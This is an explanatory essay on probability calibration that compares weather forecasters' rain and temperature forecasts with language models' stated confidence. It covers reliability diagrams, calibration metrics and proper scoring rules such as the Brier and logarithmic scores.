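# What weather forecasting's calibration record implies for training language models to state honest confidence

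## What calibration means for a forecaster and for a language model

When a weather forecaster in the United States announces a 70% chance of rain, the number is a probability of precipitation, the chance that at least 0.01 inch will fall at a given point within a set period. A language model can also attach a probability to an answer. Asked when the Suez Canal opened, a model might write "1869" and add that it is 70% sure. Anyone acting on either statement, by canceling a picnic or copying down the date, would want to know how reliable the 70% is.

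A forecaster's probability is about the weather and a language model's is about whether its own answer is right, but calibration is tested the same way for both. The forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the occasions given a 70% chance of rain, and the model is calibrated if about 70% of the answers it marks 70% are right. The same agreement must hold at 10%, 20% and the other values in use. Meteorologists call this property reliability, and it belongs to a whole set of statements rather than to any single one. Doswell and Brooks, in *Probabilistic Forecasting*, a primer from the US National Severe Storms Laboratory, point out that rain after a 10% forecast makes the forecast neither right nor wrong, since a perfectly reliable forecaster will see rain on ten of every hundred such days. Calibration concerns only how well stated probabilities match frequencies, so whether a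 calibrated speaker is also honest is a separate question.

A model is overconfident when the probabilities it states for its answers are higher than the share of those answers that are right, and underconfident when they are lower. For rain, meteorologists tend to speak of overforecasting and underforecasting, because a forecaster can state too high a probability of rain without being overconfident. For example, a forecaster who says 10% when 2% would have been right is underconfident that it will stay dry.

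### Building a reliability diagram

*Verification of Probability Forecasts* (Ebert, 2007), prepared for a workshop on checking forecasts, sorts 346 rain forecasts for Tampere, Finland, by their stated probability. The forecasts are from 2003 and were made 24 hours ahead.

| Stated chance of rain | Forecasts | Days with rain | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 46 | 1 | 2% |
| 10% | 55 | 1 | 2% |
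| 20% | 59 | 5 | 8% |
| 30% | 41 | 5 | 12% |
| 40% | 19 | 4 | 21% |
| 50% | 22 | 8 | 36% |
| 60% | 22 | 6 | 27% |
| 70% | 34 | 16 | 47% |
| 80% | 24 | 16 | 67% |
| 90% | 11 | 8 | 73% |
| 100% | 13 | 11 | 85% |

A reliability diagram plots this table, with the stated probability on the horizontal axis, the observed frequency on the vertical axis, and a point for each row. Perfect calibration would put every point on the diagonal. *Forecast verification*, a reference site that meteorologists maintain, explains that points below the diagonal mean the probabilities were too high, and points above it mean they were too low. In Tampere, every point from 10% upward falls below the diagonal. The average forecast was 37%, but it rained on 23% of the days. The diagram usually also shows the number of forecasts behind each point, because a point based on 11 days is less reliable than one based on 59.

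A forecaster who had said 23% every day that year would have been perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts wouldn't have helped anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella. Doswell and Brooks call the long-run frequency, or base rate, a "know-nothing" forecast. It lacks resolution, the separation of cases that turn out differently. Likewise, a language model that gets 60% of its questions right can be perfectly calibrated by writing "60%" after every answer.

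Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, made the equivalent table for a language model. They asked OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to choose 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of solving, and to state its probability of success for each. An audit then removed 13 that were already solved or badly posed. The model solved nine of the remaining 87, with proofs that a computer checked.

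| Stated chance of solving | Conjectures | Mean stated chance | Solved | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 2 | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 1 | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 3 | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 3 | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0 | 0% |

The model was badly overconfident, although it resolved a remarkable nine open conjectures. Its mean stated chance of success was 61.7%, but it succeeded 10.3% of the time. The left half of its reliability diagram is blank because it kept only problems that it rated at 50% or more.

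More often, researchers ask a model how confident it is in an answer it has already given. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and had them rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. They subtracted the share of right answers from the mean stated confidence, so a positive gap means overconfidence. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was severely overconfident on puzzles about physical objects and on recalling particular words from well-known books. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four kinds of question. One kind was meant to be unknowable, such as the color of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. On these questions, the strong models mostly stated 25% confidence, the chance of guessing correctly among four options, but were right more often than that.

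Even Flash-Lite was slightly underconfident on the unknowable questions, so its average over the whole test hides both this underconfidence and its overconfidence elsewhere. *Forecast verification* warns that meteorologists can hide errors in the same way when they pool dry places with wet ones. Calibration is always relative to a particular set of cases, and a model that is calibrated on one mixture of easy and hard questions may not stay calibrated when the mixture changes.

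### How many cases it takes

Suppose a forecaster is perfectly calibrated at 70%. Each such forecast ends in rain (1) with probability 0.7 and no rain (0) with probability 0.3, which gives a variance of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Over n independent forecasts, the observed frequency then has a standard error of √(0.21/n). For a single forecast that is 46 percentage points, so one outcome can't show whether the forecaster is calibrated. Ebert notes an exception for forecasts of exactly 0% or 100%, which a single outcome can prove wrong. In Tampere, it rained on one of the 46 days with a 0% forecast and stayed dry on two of the 13 days with a 100% forecast. For 100 forecasts at 70%, the standard error is about 4.6 points. Since chance alone often moves a frequency by up to two standard errors, anything from 61% to 79% would still fit perfect calibration. Reducing the standard error to 1 point takes 2,100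 forecasts, all at 70%.

Tampere had 34 forecasts at 70%, so the standard error is about 8 points. The observed 47% is almost three standard errors too low, which is hard to attribute to luck. The dip at 60%, where it rained less often than after forecasts of 50%, amounts to two rainy days and means very little. For the 17 conjectures in the 70–79% band, the 55-point shortfall is far larger than the standard error of about 11 points. The single conjecture at 90% gives almost no information. These standard errors assume that cases are independent, but wet days come in runs and some of the conjectures were linked (one argument settled two of them and another settled three), so the true margins are wider.

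A weather station that makes 34 forecasts a year would need about sixty years to collect 2,100 of them. A language model can answer that many test questions in one evaluation, so in this respect its calibration is much easier to check. But the check depends on a correct answer key. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, reviewed every answer that an automatic grader had marked wrong in a set of 100 trivia questions. Four of the answers marked wrong for one model and three for another were correct. In one case, the reference answer credited the tennis player Jimmy Connors with ten Grand Slam titles, but the model had correctly written eight. When a confident correct answer is marked wrong, the model appears overconfident. Each model made only eight or nine real errors, so a few such grading mistakes change its measured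 calibration.

### What counts as a model's confidence

Researchers use the word "confidence" for at least three different quantities. The oldest is based on next-token probabilities. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every token it could write next. For multiple-choice questions, Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, took the probabilities of the letters A to D at the point where the answer goes, rescaled them to add up to one, and used the largest. Open questions have no fixed set of options, so they used the average probability of the tokens in the answer instead, and found that it reflects how fluent the text is more than how likely it is to be true. The companies behind the leading models often withhold next-token probabilities.

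A researcher can estimate a model's confidence from the agreement among its repeated answers, without access to its internals. If the researcher asks the same question ten times and eight answers agree, the confidence is 80%. *Mind the Generation Process* (2025) objects that a model that answers "3" to "1 + 1" in eight of ten samples gets 80% confidence for a wrong answer. This also happened with trivia questions when Meyer and colleagues drew three further answers to each one from two models. All three repeated the mistake in four of one model's nine errors and two of the other's eight.

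Verbalized confidence is a probability that the model writes as part of its answer, such as "73%". It is the quantity to compare with a weather forecaster's announced probability, because it reaches the person who asked. The model produces this number as it does any other text, and the number shows some of the habits of text. Terranova and colleagues found that models preferred multiples of five and sometimes gave less than 25% confidence to the option they chose out of four, which makes no sense for a best guess.

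A model's stated confidence also changes with the wording of the request. Meyer and colleagues kept the answers fixed and reworded the question about confidence without altering its meaning, and the stated confidence crossed a threshold of 80% for between 4% and 9% of the answers. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, found a worse problem in five small Qwen2.5 models, whose stated confidence sometimes conflicted with their choices. Of 15,000 stated confidences, 13,121 were 90 or higher. The researchers also let the models choose between answering and passing, with +1 for a right answer, −2 for a wrong one and 0 for a pass. Answering has a higher expected score than passing whenever the chance of being right exceeds two thirds. Yet the models passed in 27% of the cases where they stated a confidence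 of 90 or more. In those cases, the stated confidence, the decision to pass, or both were a poor guide to the model's chance of being right.

### Two summary numbers

Expected calibration error, or ECE, condenses a reliability diagram into one figure. The researcher sorts the answers into bins by stated confidence, takes the gap between mean confidence and the share of right answers in each bin, ignores its sign, and averages the gaps with each bin weighted by its size:

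ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |mean confidence in bin − share right in bin|

An ECE of zero means perfect calibration. The 87 conjectures have an ECE of 0.513 across the five bands. The largest contribution comes from the 42 conjectures in the lowest band, where the gap is almost 48 points. The same calculation for the Tampere table gives about 0.14.

A forecast that always gives the base rate scores perfectly on ECE, even though it can't separate right answers from wrong ones. Ghosh and colleagues compared confidence signals on 842 questions, of which the models got 28% right. After a statistical correction, verbalized confidence had an ECE of 0.033, and agreement among ten answers had an ECE of 0.068. But verbalized confidence had stayed close to the base rate, and agreement had twice its resolution. ECE also depends on the number of bins. On identical data, a third signal, which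 a classifier extracted from the models' internal activity, had an ECE of 0.034 with ten bins and 0.050 with fifteen.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Meteorologists call it the ROC area. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting one half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means that every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one.

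AUROC's weakness is that it measures only the order of the probabilities, not their size. The conjecture-solving model had a respectable AUROC of 0.714, even though its probabilities were on average 50 points too high. Dividing every probability by six would bring their mean down to the true success rate without changing the AUROC. The ordering was still useful. The model solved 4 of the 17 conjectures that it had rated at 75% or more, and 5 of the other 70. In Tampere, the forecasts had an AUROC of 0.86 even though they were too wet nearly throughout.

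Which kind of confidence works best depends on the models and the questions. In the trivia study, verbalized confidence reached an AUROC of 0.956 for DeepSeek Flash and 0.937 for Claude Sonnet 5, compared with 0.765 and 0.790 for agreement. Terranova and colleagues tested open models of up to 32 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions and found that, of the signals they tried, verbalized percentages were the worst calibrated and next-token probabilities the best. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports a comparison on 50 hard science questions, with differences too small to distinguish from chance. The trivia result comes from newer and stronger models, which is some reason to think that verbalized confidence can be informative, but the evidence is weak because each model made fewer than ten errors.

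### Reinforcement learning

A language model first learns to predict text. Developers then train it further, largely by reinforcement learning. The model answers a question, and a grader gives the answer a numerical score called the reward. The grader may be a person, another model, or a program that compares the answer with a stored solution. Training then makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Over many thousands of rounds, whatever leads to high rewards becomes common, including habits the developers didn't intend. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard reward for questions with checkable answers, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Under that rule, a right answer marked "30% sure" gets the same reward as one marked "99% sure".

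## How well calibrated weather forecasters are

Before weather forecasters gave percentages, they used words. In *An Experiment in Probability Precipitation Forecasting*, an account of a trial at the US Weather Bureau's Philadelphia office, Stallard complained that some forecasters wrote "chance" when they meant 50% and others when they meant less than 20%. To avoid criticism, many predicted rain or no rain even when they couldn't reliably tell which was coming.

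A few forecasters had attached numbers to their forecasts long before. In 1906 W. E. Cooke, the government astronomer of Western Australia, described giving each forecast a figure to show how sure he was of it. In 1920 the Weather Bureau's office in Roswell, New Mexico, issued percentages for rain in the Pecos Valley. According to Wilks, in *Probability Forecasting, Quantitative Decision Modeling, and the Economic Value of Forecasts*, C. Hallenbeck's paper of that year may be the first description of forecasts in the modern form, with a numerical probability for a clearly defined event.

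Regular programs came much later. Winkler and Murphy (1975), in *Point and Area Precipitation Probability Forecasts*, date the first to 1955, when the Travelers Weather Service, a private company, began issuing precipitation probabilities in Hartford, Connecticut. The Weather Bureau followed in Los Angeles in 1956 and San Francisco in 1957, and extended the forecasts to the whole country in 1965. Murphy and Winkler (1973), in *Subjective Probability Forecasting Experiments in Meteorology*, recall some initial resistance from the public and the forecasters.

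Even supporters of the new probability forecasts didn't know how far to trust them. In 1966, before seeing any results, the meteorologist Edward Epstein, who argued for them, wrote down how he would interpret a 50% forecast. According to Wilks, he thought the true chance of rain could easily be anywhere from 20% to 80%. He was about as confident in the forecast as a record of ten earlier forecasts would have justified.

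### The record for rain

By then, the Philadelphia office had finished a trial that ran from February 1963 to January 1965. Four times a day, the forecaster on duty gave a probability of rain for each of the coming 12-hour periods, and a gauge at the airport showed whether it had rained. The table shows Stallard's counts for the periods 12–24 and 36–48 hours after the weather map the forecaster used. Some counts include half-forecasts because the staff split forecasts of 15% and 25% equally between the neighboring rows.

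| Stated chance of rain | Forecasts, 12–24 hours | Observed frequency | Forecasts, 36–48 hours | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | 781 | 3% | 285 | 7% |
| 10% | 197.5 | 10% | 190.5 | 16% |
| 20% | 157 | 19% | 123.5 | 21% |
| 30% | 67.5 | 33% | 46 | 34% |
| 40% | 49 | 37% | 30 | 33% |
| 50% | 23 | 52% | 16 | 31% |
| 60% | 61 | 61% | 27 | 52% |
| 70% | 32 | 69% | 10 | 70% |
| 80% | 35 | 80% | 2 | 100% |
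| 90% | 41 | 83% | 1 | 0% |
| Over 90% | 18 | 89% | 0 | – |

For the nearer period, the Philadelphia forecasts have an expected calibration error of about 0.01, compared with 0.14 for the Tampere forecasts. More than half of the Philadelphia forecasts were under 10%, where it is hard to be far wrong, but the error stays below 0.02 when those are excluded. Some of this low error is luck. With only 23 forecasts at 50%, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have a standard error of 10 percentage points, and the Philadelphia forecasters were off by 2. They were about that close in every row from 10% to 80%.

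Larger samples followed once there was a nationwide program. Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, concluded from routine forecasts and experiments that forecasters could state reliable probabilities for both rain and temperature. Their later review, *Probability forecasting in meteorology* (1984), describes meteorology as the only field with very large sets of probability forecasts that have been checked in detail. Wilks cites one set of about 12,000 rain forecasts from half a year in 1980. He describes the calibration of the official forecasts over many years as excellent and thinks users can take the probabilities at face value.

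Bickel, Floehr and Kim (2011) ran a much larger check, with less favorable results, in *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers*. They collected 1.4 million forecasts that the National Weather Service, the Weather Bureau's successor, published for 734 places between November 2008 and October 2010. For April to September, they found most of the stated probabilities "not well calibrated." On average, the forecasts understated the chance of rain. In those months, next-day forecasts averaged 19%, but it rained 22% of the time. Forecasts for the third day averaged 16%, and it again rained 22% of the time.

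This result is less damning than it sounds, for two reasons. First, the study counted forecasts as calibrated only if the observed frequency fell inside a band that would contain 99% of results if the forecasts were perfectly calibrated, and with so many forecasts that band is very narrow. For a probability of 50% stated 10,000 times, it extends only 1.3 percentage points to either side, so forecasts can fail the test because of a gap too small to matter for everyday plans. Second, the band would be wider if it allowed for dependence between forecasts, as Bickel and colleagues acknowledge.

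The other feature is that the Weather Service's website didn't show probabilities of 0% and seldom showed 10%, so the researchers counted every blank as 0%. Some of those blanks must have been 10% forecasts. Forecasters in Philadelphia had used 10% between 14% and 21% of the time for periods up to 36 hours ahead. If their successors did the same, counting those forecasts as zero would lower the average forecast by 1.4 to 2.1 points. That could account for about half or more of the 3-point next-day shortfall from April to September, but only about a third of the 6-point shortfall on the third day, so the later forecasts were probably somewhat too dry.

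### Temperature intervals

One probability is enough for a rain forecast because rain either falls or doesn't. For temperature, a forecaster can state a range and the probability that the temperature will fall inside it. People in laboratory experiments tend to make such ranges too narrow, so the true value falls outside them more often than they expect.

Murphy and Winkler (1975), in *The Use of Credible Intervals in Temperature Forecasting*, asked nine working forecasters for temperature intervals, four in Denver in 1972–73 and five in Milwaukee in 1974–75. On each shift, the forecasters first chose a median, the temperature they thought the actual high or low was equally likely to fall above or below. Five of them then split the range below the median into two equally likely parts, split the outer part again in the same way, and did the same above the median. The inner pair of dividing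 points marked a 50% interval and the outer pair a 75% interval. The other four forecasters used intervals with a fixed width of 5°F or 9°F around the median and stated the probability that the temperature would fall inside.

| Interval | Denver, stated | Denver, inside | Milwaukee, stated | Milwaukee, inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Width chosen for 50% | 50% | 45.5% | 50% | 53.9% |
| Width chosen for 75% | 75% | 73.5% | 75% | 79.4% |
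| Fixed at 5°F (average) | 60% | 46% | 47% | 40% |
| Fixed at 9°F (average) | 80% | 66% | 72% | 66% |

The forecasters who chose their own widths showed little sign of the usual overconfidence. Denver's 45.5% is about one standard error below 50%, and Milwaukee's intervals were, if anything, slightly too wide. They achieved this with 50% intervals that averaged only about 6°F wide, whereas intervals based on the previous five years' temperatures for the month would have needed to be more than 14°F wide.

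The forecasters who used fixed widths were overconfident, especially in Denver, where the 14-point gap is too large to put down to chance. They may have done worse than the forecasters who chose their own widths because people judge a range better than a probability, or because the forecasters themselves differed. Each city had only two forecasters using fixed widths, and they were not the same people who chose their own.

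Murphy and Winkler suggest that experience and a real working setting helped. Most of the group had forecast the weather for many years, and all had at least some practice with rain probabilities. But the forecaster who seemed to do best, in Milwaukee, had only a year and a half of experience, the least of the nine. That forecaster's 50% intervals contained the temperature 53% of the time and were the narrowest, at 4.8°F. None of the nine had a computer forecast that gave probabilities for temperature. Their guidance was a single number, so they had to judge the uncertainty themselves.

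### Skill over the decades

Meteorologists use a skill score to measure how much forecasts improve on the base rate. They first calculate the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting rain as 1 and no rain as 0. Skill is the percentage by which this score is lower than the score from always stating the base rate. Negative skill means the forecasts did worse than the base rate.

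*A 20-Year Summary of National Weather Service Verification Results* (Carter and Polger, 1986) found that the skill of rain forecasts had risen significantly across the country since 1966. *National Weather Service Public Forecast Verification Summary April 1973 to March 1978* (Cooley, Zbar and colleagues) had described gradual improvement over the five years it covered. But the meteorologist Ramage argued in 1982 that the gains from 1966 to 1978 were negligible except in certain regions in winter.

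The improvement is easier to see over a longer span. In Stallard's counts from the 1960s, forecasts for Philadelphia had a skill of 39% at 12–24 hours and only 10% at 36–48 hours. In the 2008–10 data of Bickel and colleagues, next-day forecasts for the Northeast had a skill of 50% from October to March and 40% from April to September, and second-day forecasts had 43% and 32%. Second-day forecasts had therefore become about as good as next-day forecasts were in the 1960s, while next-day forecasts had improved much less. This is a rough comparison because it compares one city with a region, and the later figures cover only the daytime in the East. A smaller national sample from 1992 gives mixed evidence. Its forecasts had less skill than those of 2008–10 for the second and third days, but more for the next day in the colder months (57% against 47%).

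Forecasts made further ahead are less skillful, but they can still be well calibrated. In the 2008–10 data, almost all the skill that the Weather Service lost between the first day and the third came from a drop in resolution. Its forecasters knew less about the third day, so they stayed closer to the base rate. In the colder months, the standard deviation of their stated probabilities fell from about 30 points to 23. The Philadelphia forecasters were also more cautious further ahead, giving a 70% chance or higher in 126 of 1,462 forecasts for the nearer period but only 13 of 731 for the later one.

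Although the forecasters were cautious, their probabilities were still sometimes off. At 36–48 hours, rain followed only 5 of the 16 forecasts of 50%. Stallard concluded that beyond 36 hours the average forecaster couldn't distinguish probabilities between 40% and 100% to within 10 points. He suggested that public forecasts that far ahead use steps of 20 points.

Forecasts become much worse when the stated probabilities stay extreme even as less is known about the weather. Bickel and colleagues also checked two private companies and found that The Weather Channel's forecasts had negative skill for the eighth and ninth days, as did CustomWeather's from the seventh day on. In the warmer months, The Weather Channel's probabilities were more spread out for the eighth day than for the next day. The eighth-day probabilities came straight from a computer, and no forecaster had adjusted them.

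### Extreme probabilities and unfamiliar events

The Philadelphia forecasters were least reliable when they were nearly sure. It rained after 50 (85%) of their 59 next-day forecasts of 90% or more. Small gaps also matter when the forecast chance of rain is low. For the three periods from 12 to 48 hours ahead, the forecasts below 10% averaged 2%, 3% and 4%, and it rained 2.8%, 5.3% and 7.0% of the time. Someone willing to pour concrete at a 4% risk of rain was taking a 7% risk. That 3-point gap adds little to expected calibration error, even though the risk was almost twice the forecast.

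Calibration is harder to measure for rare events. Rain fell in about 22% of the 12-hour periods in the 2008–10 data, so forecasters see it often. For an event with a 1% chance, it takes about 2,500 forecasts at that probability to reduce the standard error of the observed frequency to 0.2 percentage points. A good record for rain is therefore weak evidence about how well calibrated a forecaster's probabilities are for rare events such as tornadoes.

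Forecasters can be well calibrated on one question and poorly calibrated on a similar one, as an experiment in St. Louis showed. Between November 1972 and March 1973, 14 forecasters gave probabilities of rain at individual gauges and the probability of rain at one or more of 20 gauges across the metropolitan area. Winkler and Murphy found that the probabilities for individual gauges were quite reliable, but those for the whole area were far too low.

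The forecasters were also inconsistent. Rain at any gauge counts as rain in the area, so the probability for the area can't be lower than the highest probability for a single gauge, and it should usually be higher. But Murphy and Winkler found that the two were identical in 89% of 771 sets of forecasts, and that the area's probability was lower in another 8%. These forecasters were professionals who stated rain probabilities on every public forecasting shift. In a survey of almost 700 Weather Service forecasters, only 40% preferred the official definition of the probability of precipitation, the chance of rain at a point, while 36% preferred the chance of rain somewhere in the area.

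## How a scoring rule rewards stating what one believes

Grading weather forecasters can tempt them to forecast something other than what they expect. Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau called this "playing the system" in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). He observed that forecasters often find it easier to work out how a forecast will affect their grade than to work out the weather. He wanted a grading scheme that would not influence forecasters in any undesirable way. He thought such a scheme was difficult and perhaps impossible to devise in general, but believed he had found one for probability forecasts.

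### Finley's tornado forecasts

In an experiment from March to May 1884, Sergeant J. P. Finley of the US Army Signal Corps forecast whether conditions in each of 18 districts favored tornadoes. He published the results that year, and *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) pools them.

| | Tornado followed | No tornado followed |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast "tornado" | 28 | 72 |
| Forecast "no tornado" | 23 | 2,680 |

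Finley reported that his tornado forecasts were right 96.6% of the time. Two months later, G. K. Gilbert pointed out that always forecasting "no tornado" would have been right 98.2% of the time.

Yet Finley's forecasts were informative. A tornado followed 28% of his tornado forecasts but only 0.9% of the others, so a tornado was about 33 times as likely when he forecast one. Percent correct rewards forecasting a tornado only when the chance is above 50%, and the chance was well below that for most of Finley's warnings. A forecaster who wanted the best score would therefore have had to withhold this information.

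Within six months, Gilbert, the philosopher C. S. Peirce and the mathematician M. H. Doolittle each proposed a better measure. Gilbert, for example, subtracted the number of correct tornado forecasts Finley could have expected by luck, about two of the 28. The three measures use different scales, and Finley scored 0.216 on Gilbert's, 0.523 on Peirce's and 0.142 on Doolittle's. But all three applied to yes-or-no forecasts, and a forecaster who thought the chance of a tornado was 28% still had no way to say so.

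### Why the Brier score rewards honesty

For a single rain forecast, the Brier score is (q − x)², where q is the stated probability of rain and x is 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Brier's original formula also added the squared error for "no rain", so his scores run from 0 to 2 and are twice those meteorologists usually report today.

Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of rain is p but states q. With probability p it rains and the score is (1 − q)². With probability 1 − p it stays dry and the score is q². The score the forecaster should expect is therefore

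p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p − 2pq + q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term, p(1 − p), doesn't depend on what the forecaster says. The other term, (q − p)², is zero if q equals p and positive otherwise, so stating anything other than p worsens the expected score by that amount. A forecaster who believes 70% expects a score of 0.21 for saying 70%, 0.25 for saying 90% and 0.30 for saying 100%.

A scoring rule is proper if forecasters cannot improve their expected score by stating something other than what they believe, and strictly proper if doing so always worsens it. The Brier score is strictly proper. In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (2005), Gneiting and Raftery trace the term to a 1968 paper by Winkler and Murphy, and the idea at least as far back as the statistician I. J. Good in 1952.

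Brier illustrated his score with ten actual forecasts, and it rained on three of those occasions. On today's scale, where lower is better, the forecasts scored 0.095, while saying 30% every time would have scored 0.21. He predicted that a forecaster who gave only probabilities of zero or one without the skill to justify them would soon learn that he was "fooling nobody but himself." A Weather Bureau group had used the score for several months on experimental rain forecasts, and some of its members had criticized it. Brier attributed most of the criticism to misunderstanding, or to disillusionment at how rarely anyone could forecast rain with much confidence.

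Finley's forecasts would have scored better as probabilities. Read as statements of 100% and 0%, they have a Brier score of 0.034, which is worse than the 0.018 for always saying 0%. If he had said 28% whenever he said "tornado" and 0.9% whenever he said "no tornado", he would have scored 0.0153. Always stating the base rate of 1.8% would have scored 0.0179, so the restated forecasts improve on it by 14.2%. This equals Doolittle's 0.142 because his formula is algebraically identical to this improvement when there are only two kinds of forecast. The restatement favors Finley because it uses the observed tornado frequencies, which he couldn't have known in advance.

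### Rules that reward exaggeration

Squaring the error may look like an arbitrary choice, but the plain distance between forecast and outcome has a serious flaw. A forecaster who believes p and states q then expects an error of

p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q = p + (1 − 2p)q

Suppose a forecaster believes an event has probability p, states q, and is scored by the absolute difference between q and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). The expected error is a straight line in q. If p is above one half, the line slopes down and the best statement is 100%. If p is below one half, the best statement is 0%. A forecaster who believes 70% expects an error of 0.42 from saying so and only 0.30 from claiming certainty, so the rule rewards hiding doubt. Jolliffe and Stephenson conclude in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable* that under this rule, moving to 0 or 1 always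 improves the expected score (except at exactly 50%, where every statement does equally well).

Percent correct has a different weakness when one applies it to probabilities by counting a forecast as right if the outcome it called more likely happens. A forecaster who believes an event has a 70% chance then expects the same score from saying 51%, 70% or 100%. Gneiting and Raftery class this rule as proper but not strictly proper, because an honest forecast gets the best expected score but an exaggerated one can score equally well. The correctness-only reward for language models has the same defect in a more extreme form, since it ignores stated confidence altogether.

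Rescaling can also make a proper rule improper. The skill score divides a forecaster's Brier score by the Brier score of always forecasting the base rate. If the base rate comes from the same days as the forecasts, then in a fairly dry place the divisor is smaller when rain is unusually rare, and errors count for more. Forecasters can therefore gain by stating a slightly lower chance of rain than they believe. Jolliffe and Stephenson note that using a base rate from other years avoids this problem. The gain becomes negligible with many forecasts, so it is no reason to doubt the skill figures for the large weather samples.

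### The logarithmic score

Infinitely many scoring rules are strictly proper, and Gneiting and Raftery give a general recipe for them that builds on work by McCarthy in 1956 and Savage in 1971. For a yes-or-no event, the recipe starts with a curve showing an honest forecaster's expected score at each belief p. For the Brier score, this curve is p(1 − p), an arch that is highest at 50%. The height at p of the straight line that touches the arch at q is the expected score of someone who believes p but states q. The line lies above the arch everywhere except where it touches, so stating anything other than one's belief always gives a higher, and therefore worse, expected score. Any other curve that bends the same way throughout gives another strictly proper rule.

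The best-known alternative is the logarithmic score, the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. Someone who believes p and states q expects a score of −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q). The slope of this expression with respect to q is (1 − p)/(1 − q) − p/q, which is zero only at q = p, where the expected penalty is lowest. Both rules therefore reward forecasters for stating what they believe, but they differ greatly in the penalty for a confident mistake.

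| Stated probability of an event that didn't happen | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 70% | 0.49 | 1.20 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 2.30 |
| 99% | 0.98 | 4.61 |
| 99.9% | 0.998 | 6.91 |
| 100% | 1 | infinite |

Raising a forecast from 99% to 100% adds little to the possible penalty under the Brier score, whereas under the logarithmic score a single wrong forecast at 100% makes the forecaster's average infinitely bad. The one rainy day after a 0% forecast in Tampere would do this to the average for the whole year, but it adds only 0.003 to the Brier score.

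The choice of scoring rule also matters for rare events. If a forecaster knows that the chance of a tornado is 1% but says 0.1%, the understatement raises the expected Brier score by less than 1% and the expected logarithmic score by 25%. Gneiting and Raftery, following Schervish, relate such differences to the decisions people make with forecasts. One person might act on any chance of rain above 5%, and another only above 50%. A proper score adds up the losses of users with different thresholds, and each rule weights those thresholds differently. The Brier score gives every threshold t the same weight, while the logarithmic score gives it a weight of 1/(t(1 − t)), so a threshold of 1% counts about 25 times as much as one of 50%. The logarithmic score is therefore the better choice if people will act on small risks, provided nobody states 0% or 100% carelessly.

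### Splitting the Brier score

A forecaster can get a poor Brier score by being badly calibrated or by failing to distinguish rainy days from dry ones. *External Correspondence* (Yates, 1982) explains how Sanders in 1963 and Murphy in 1973 separated these two faults.

Sort the forecasts into groups by stated probability. In group k, the forecaster stated f and the event followed a share o of the time. The algebra of the honesty proof works within each group if the observed frequency o takes the place of the belief p, so the group's average score is (f − o)² + o(1 − o). Averaging over all forecasts gives Sanders's split:

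Brier score = mean of (f − o)² + mean of o(1 − o)

Murphy went on to split the last term. Let b be the base rate over all the forecasts together. The group frequencies average to b, so the mean of o² is b² plus the mean of (o − b)². Substituting this gives

Brier score = mean of (f − o)² − mean of (o − b)² + b(1 − b)

or reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty. Reliability is a penalty here, despite its name, and a perfectly calibrated forecaster has a reliability of zero. Resolution measures how far the groups' frequencies lie from the base rate, and it lowers the score. Uncertainty is the score for always stating the base rate. It depends on the weather and not on the forecaster.

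Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance of rain on 60 days and a 70% chance on another 40. It rains on 6 of the 60 days and 28 of the 40, so both probabilities exactly match how often it rained, and the base rate is 34%.

- Uncertainty is 0.34 × 0.66 = 0.2244.
- Resolution is 0.6 × (0.10 − 0.34)² + 0.4 × (0.70 − 0.34)² = 0.0864.
- Reliability is 0.

The Brier score is 0.2244 − 0.0864 = 0.138. The table compares it with what other forecasters would have scored on the same days.

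| Forecasts | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% on the 60 days, 70% on the 40 | 0 | 0.0864 | 0.138 |
| 0% on the 60 days, 90% on the 40 | 0.022 | 0.0864 | 0.160 |
| 34% every day | 0 | 0 | 0.2244 |
| 50% every day | 0.0256 | 0 | 0.250 |
| 70% on the 60 days, 10% on the 40 | 0.36 | 0.0864 | 0.498 |

The forecaster who says 0% and 90% sorts the days equally well but exaggerates, which adds 0.6 × 0.10² + 0.4 × 0.20² = 0.022 to the score. The total is still much better than the score for saying 34% every day, which is perfectly calibrated. The forecaster in the bottom row sorts the days into the right groups but assigns them the wrong probabilities. Resolution is unchanged, because it depends only on how the forecaster groups the days. Yates describes an analyst who gives probabilities such as 0% and 20% whenever the stock market is about to rise and 10% or 30%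 whenever it isn't. The analyst's resolution is perfect, but anyone who took the numbers literally would be badly misled.

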